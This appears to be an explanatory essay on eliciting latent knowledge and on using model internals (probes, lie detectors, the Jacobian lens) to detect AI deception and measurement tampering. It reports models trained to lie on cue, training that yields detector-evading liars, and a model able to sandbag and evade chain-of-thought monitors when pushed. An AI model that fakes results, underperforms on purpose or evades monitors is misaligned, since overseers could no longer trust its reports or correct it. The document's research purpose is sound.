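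The same discussion raised a harder case, in which an AI connects the camera to a box that simulates exactly what people expect to see. From then on, the predictor forecasts the same pictures as it would if all were well. One participant argued that at this point the predictor has no latent knowledge of the difference. Another answered that it does know about the tampering, because it had to reason about it to predict how the camera would end up connected to the box. If so, the reporter may have to read the predictor's state while it is working through the plan, because later states may contain no trace of the tampering.

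The predictor may also have information about the hack but not about where the diamond is. Once the camera shows a forged picture, what happens to the diamond no longer affects the video, so the predictor can predict the video without tracking the diamond. The owners would do better to ask whether the camera is working than whether the diamond is safe.

### Is this just interpretability?

Some critics think ELK reduces to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Speakers of either language can correct someone learning to translate between the two, but a reporter trained on human answers gets corrections only from the human side. If the reporter mistakes some other part of the predictor for its concept of "diamond", nothing in the predictor corrects the error, so training can settle on any interpretation that produces the right labels. On this view, developers should train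 the reporter on the work of people who have studied the network's parts, and should follow each concept from when it first appears in training.

Christiano and colleagues came close to agreeing when they concluded that labels alone probably can't separate the two reporters and began to penalise reporters for how they work. Christiano now describes the most ambitious interpretability research as quite similar to ARC's agenda. The main difference is that interpretability researchers usually want an account that a person can follow, even if it covers only part of the network. ARC expects a complete explanation to be perhaps as large as the network and just as hard for people to read, and wants an algorithm that can use it.

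## What can be read from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works for any network. In most experiments with white-box access (the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs), researchers build a detector for only one kind of lie or fake and measure how often it works on actual models.

Such a detector could plausibly give evaluators evidence the agent hasn't shaped. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. Training on an evaluator's judgments changes the activations only because they affect the output she sees, so the agent gets no reward for making them misleading. If the agent has to represent a hacked camera to plan around it, she may be able to find that representation. For this to work, the agent must encode the fact in a form the detector can find, and the detector's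 results must not be used in training.

### Probes and their scores

The usual detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact off a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many texts for which they know the right answer, and record the activations at a chosen layer and position. Each text then has a list of numbers $h$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. The probe's output is

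$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. The researchers adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

as small as possible on average. The model itself doesn't change. A probe of this kind is linear, so it can find only facts that the model encodes along a single direction in its activations.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen genuine example higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three genuine repairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two fakes score 0.6 and 0.1, the genuine repair scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

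An evaluator who has to accept or reject work also needs a threshold, and a high AUROC can make her decisions seem more accurate than they are. The table assumes that the scores of real and fake work follow bell curves of equal width, and that she sets the threshold to accept 5% of the fakes.

| AUROC | Share of genuine work she rejects |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | 64% |
| 0.88 | 49% |
| 0.93 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
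| 0.99 | 5% |

Actual scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the figures give some idea of what the results below would mean in use.

### Real and fake diamonds

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on detecting measurement tampering from what a model had learned about the measurements. They built four datasets in which each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. In the trusted examples, the situation is simple enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are right. In the untrusted examples, the measurements may be wrong, and the detector is never given the true outcomes. When every measurement is positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. The AUROC measures how well a detector separates the two.

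| Dataset | What the measurements check | What really matters | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | Whether the diamond is still there | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | What an auditor learns from a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | Whether the company has the money | 0.91 |
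| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met the condition for adding them | 0.75 |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | Whether the program is correct | 0.80 |

The vault is a list in a short Python program, and the robber and the protector are pieces of code that change it. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and other code makes the vault report the right shine and print "Diamond". In the stories, an AI has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the ground truth in this dataset is one model's judgment about fictional events.

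Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the false ones, much as the SmartVault's predictor forecasts what its camera will show. The model's activations must then contain information about whether all the measurements will be positive. They may also contain information about the outcome. A probe trained on trusted examples can learn to read either, because the two always agree in those examples. Researchers can therefore use this setup to test whether a probe behaves like a human simulator or a direct translator.

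The most successful technique, called probing for evidence of tampering, uses examples in which the measurements contradict one another. If the vault prints "Diamond" but contains nothing hard enough to be one, something has interfered, even if nobody knows what. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such examples from trusted ones, then applied it to untrusted examples whose measurements all agreed. Another technique, dirtiness probing, trains a probe to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, in the hope that it will score the fakes as less like the trusted examples than the real ones are.

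Another technique removes the misleading information before training the probe. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points from the average activations of untrusted examples with a failed measurement to the average for those with none. The probe then sees only

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u,$$

from which no linear probe can recover the overall measurement. Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model instead of adding a probe. It leaves the untrusted positives out when training the overall prediction, so the model has no reason to connect clever tampering with a positive result.

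On the vault data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no technique came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that the best techniques almost matched it. If the scores follow bell curves, an evaluator using the best detector would have to reject about a third of the good work to catch 95% of the fakes. She could at least set the threshold without knowing any true answers. Roger and colleagues did this by fitting two bell curves to the scores. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

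A technique may work for a different reason than its designers intended. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90 even without the part meant to preserve the model's separate clues about tampering. Replacing the familiar words and symbols in the vault programs with arbitrary letters also made little difference, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in this dataset instead of their general knowledge of code.

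The other datasets were harder. On the stories, all three kinds of probe beat the simple baselines, but none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. On the text dataset, the two probes that looked for tampering or strangeness beat the baselines, but only modestly. On function correctness, the dataset most like program repair, no new technique beat the baselines.

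Even the probe trained on the true answers did badly on the programs, perhaps because the model never worked out whether they were correct. To predict a test's result, the model could look for mistakes only in the lines of code that the test runs. White-box access can't reveal a fact that the model hasn't computed, and an agent trained to pass tests may have little use for knowing whether its program works on other inputs.

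### What failed tampering leaves behind

Roger and colleagues still think tampering may be easier to detect than most other information in a model. If an agent hacks only one of two cameras, the pictures don't match, whereas both cameras show an empty pedestal when an honest attempt to protect the diamond fails. People can therefore label examples of botched tampering without knowing the truth.

Suppose an agent tries to falsify three measurements and succeeds with each 80% of the time, independently. It falsifies all three in 51% of attempts and none in about 1%. In the other 48%, the measurements disagree, and researchers can use those attempts to train a detector. If the agent's success rate rises to 99%, the measurements disagree in only 3% of attempts, so there are fewer examples to train on as tampering becomes harder to notice. To get more examples, Roger and colleagues suggest that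 people could stage partial tampering themselves, or train a model to tamper in a setting where it does little harm. A detector trained on these examples might miss methods that an agent would find only in ordinary training.

A model's internals can also indicate why measurements agree. When a diamond is real, it explains the shine, the hardness and the printed description, but when it is fake, a separate trick may produce each of them. Mechanistic anomaly detection might pick up that difference.

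Roger and colleagues call these arguments speculative. Some ways of tampering might leave no evidence even when they fail. A detector might also be unable to tell an agent that tampers from one that protects the cameras against someone else's tampering, because both situations involve an attempt that could have left traces. The text and programming datasets have no such traces. A program that passes some tests and fails others is usually just a bad program. The techniques may have done worse on these datasets for that reason, or the techniques may be weak.

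The team later compared its problem with weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope it will outperform the weaker model. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that developers are more likely to succeed at detecting tampering than at solving the general problem. This seems plausible if evaluators can get several measurements that are reliable until someone interferes with them. Such measurements are easier to get for a power plant than for a research argument.

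### Models that answer falsely on cue

In the vault experiments, people or programs wrote the tampering and the model only predicted its effects. Other researchers train the model itself to give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They built 12 datasets with this pattern.

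Linear probes could usually read the right answer from a model's middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. The best method used contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer. It recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model's outputs scored 0.90 without Bob and 0.40 with him, the probe would score 0.845 in Bob's contexts.

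For questions harder than those used to train the probe, the figure was 75%, or 0.775 in the same illustration. Performance on harder questions matters because evaluators can label only questions they understand. Christiano and colleagues feared that a probe might learn something that works only on easy questions, but this one mostly kept working on the harder ones. Mallen and colleagues also tried a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

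These results make the human simulator seem less inevitable than it does in theory. But the models had presumably learned the right answers long before they were trained to make mistakes, and a name in the prompt signaled when to make them. An agent rewarded for fakes throughout a long training run might store what it knows in a form that is harder to read, or never represent the true answer separately from the rewarded one.

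### Asking, probing and auditing

Probing a model's internals doesn't necessarily detect lies better than questioning the model. Anthropic tested ways of detecting lies, including lies that it had trained models to tell. Asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which scored 0.88, was to ask the same kind of question to a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to be more honest. Truth probes and several other complicated methods did worse than these simpler methods.

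Examining the model more directly therefore gave worse evidence. This may be partly because Anthropic had trained the models to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, so a model could make a false claim in one conversation and correctly classify it as false in another. A model rewarded for deceiving a reviewer who asks follow-up questions would probably be less forthcoming. Access to the weights still helped here, because someone without it might be unable to train the more honest version. But if the bell-curve assumption held, even a method scoring 0.88 would have to reject about half of all true statements to catch 95% of the lies.

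Models also sometimes fail to report a disturbance that shows up in their internal predictions. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changes a model's answer while the model is writing it. The researchers measured surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits for a word to which the model assigns probability $p$, so a word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models. Some models repaired the answer without comment, and in most cases the answer went off course, but almost no model reported that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

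These results show that an honest-seeming report can leave out information that simple measurements reveal. An evaluator who only asks the model what happened may get a sincere "nothing unusual happened" even if the model's predictions changed sharply. This isn't evidence of deception, because somebody else did the tampering and the models had nothing to hide.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measured more directly what access adds. In one part, the auditor had to detect a model whose prediction didn't belong to its supposed input. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, or chance, however much data or computation the auditor used. It rose as the auditor gained access to more of the hidden layers. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a bigger probe seldom helped much.

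The researchers built the manipulation to produce plausible outputs, so the failure of the output-only audit isn't surprising. Each reported score is also the best of 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes typically perform. The experiment is still useful because it shows that extra effort can't always replace access. If an honest and a dishonest system produce outputs that look the same, a more sophisticated analysis of those outputs won't tell them apart. Real deception is rarely that well hidden. Many of the agents that cheated on recent benchmarks left plain evidence in their commands, and an auditor could catch them without seeing any activations.

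### Words that a model is ready to say

Probes need labelled examples, which evaluators lack in the cases that worry them most. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a technique that starts from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. As *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, it measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Written in a simplified form for a word $v$, it uses the direction

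$$g_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\ell_v}{\partial h}\right],$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score the model gives that word later in its output. If the activations $h$ point strongly along $g_v$, the model is in a state that tends to lead to that word, whether or not it writes the word this time.

The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small part of the brain's activity that is available for report and deliberate thought. In Anthropic's example, a model with "France" active in its J-space can go on to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still talked normally but could no longer do its more complicated reasoning. The interventions show that the model uses these representations, whereas a probe can pick up information in the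 activations that has no effect on what the model does.

An evaluator could use such a lens to look for a concept like "fake" or "hidden test" while an agent works on a repair. She wouldn't need anyone to label successful fakes beforehand, so the labellers' blind spots would matter less. She would still have to decide which words to look for, and she might miss a concept that no word describes well.

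The lens might also detect planned deception better than misleading habits. Anthropic says that simple recall, grammar and fluent speech don't depend on the J-space. If an agent has to reason through several steps to fool a reviewer, some of that reasoning probably passes through the J-space. But if training has made the agent close with reassuring messages out of habit, there may be no deceptive thought to read, and the evaluator would have to detect that the program doesn't work.

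### Training on a detector's verdict

A developer with a working detector will be tempted to use it in training. Let $D(h)$ be its suspicion that the agent is lying. The reward becomes

$$r=J(o)-\lambda D(h),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The activations now affect the reward directly, and the detector's verdict becomes one more observation to satisfy. Training can raise this reward by making the agent honest, or by making its lies look honest to the detector. Experiments have shown that models can learn to defeat detectors that read their internals.

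In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave included a lie detector in the step that labels responses for training, then checked whether the trained models were honest or had learned to get lies past it. The outcome depended on how much the model explored new responses, how many lies the detector caught, and how strongly training held the model close to its starting point. GRPO, which trains a model on its own new attempts, could produce evasive models that deceived in over 85% of cases. It also produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the starting point was strong enough. With direct preference optimization, which in this experiment used responses collected beforehand, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

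Exploration matters because it can lead a model to lies that the detector usually misses. Suppose an undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth and a detected one earns 1 less, so lying earns more on average if the detector catches under half of the lies. The detector initially catches 90% of the model's lies overall. Of these lies, 90% are of a common kind that it catches 99% of the time, and 10% are of a rare kind that it catches 9% of the time. Training removes the common lies and rewards the rare ones. As the rare kind takes over, the detector's success rate on the remaining lies falls from 90% toward 9%. A model that learns only from old responses will seldom see the rare kind, and a model held close to its starting point can't easily come to use it often.

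The lie detector in that study worked well outside its training data. In an example that Cundy and Gleave examined by hand, its verdict depended heavily on whether the response was true, but also partly on irrelevant features of the text. One example isn't enough to establish how much those features mattered, but any reliance on them gives training a way to change the verdict without removing the lie.

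Evaluators can avoid the problem by using the detector only as an alarm. They lose some of that protection if they repeatedly discard models that set it off, just as they would if they did this with a held-out camera. The vault experiments don't show how well their detectors would work in either case, because Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets in which no agent was trying, or being trained, to avoid detection. A score of 0.93 on such data is best understood as a measure of how well the detector works when it is first put into use.

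### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers already use monitoring models to check it for signs of misconduct. The chain of thought is easier to understand than activations, but training can shape it like any other text the model produces.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

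Gizmodo quotes Astra's system card, the longer safety document, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present made it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Forkast reports that a measure of a model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, and they don't show that it does so on its own. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The decline in monitorability makes that comparison harder to interpret. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as much. Nothing suggests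 that the decline was that large in ordinary use, and OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment. But a lower flag count can establish an improvement only if the monitors work about equally well on both models.

OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported. That fits the evidence on probes and lie detectors, which work well enough to be worth using but have not been shown to be able to replace this monitoring if written reasoning stopped being informative.

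### A test on fakes that evaluators missed

Most of these detectors were tested on lies or tampering that researchers had arranged. To settle whether white-box access can reveal deception that shaped evidence hides, researchers would need cases in which an agent faked its result without anyone telling or training it to lie, and the evaluators believed the result.

METR (2025) noted that researchers lacked public, labelled examples of realistic misconduct for testing their monitors. It collected 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, with both natural and prompted misbehaviour, and released 7,179 of them. These transcripts are a clear improvement over stories about fictional bank accounts. But people can label faked work only if they recognise it, and transcripts don't include the model's activations, so such a collection can't by itself show whether probes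 find what reviewers miss.

A better test would combine white-box access with a measurement that nobody uses until the end. Agents would do ordinary work for ordinary evaluators, and the researchers would store the agents' activations. Months later, an expensive independent check would establish which approved results were real. The researchers would then compare a probe on the stored activations with a monitor that reads only outputs, using only the attempts that had fooled the evaluators.

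Suppose the evaluators approve 5,000 attempts and the later check shows that 100 are fakes. If a probe catches 90 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it also flags 5% of the 4,900 genuine results, it raises 245 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its 335 warnings are wrong. The probe could still greatly help an evaluator who has time to investigate 335 cases but not 5,000. To measure how much white-box access had added, she could count how many of the same 90 fakes the output-only monitor caught with the same number of warnings. To find out whether the probe could also guide training, the researchers would have to train a new agent with it and repeat the later check on that agent's work.
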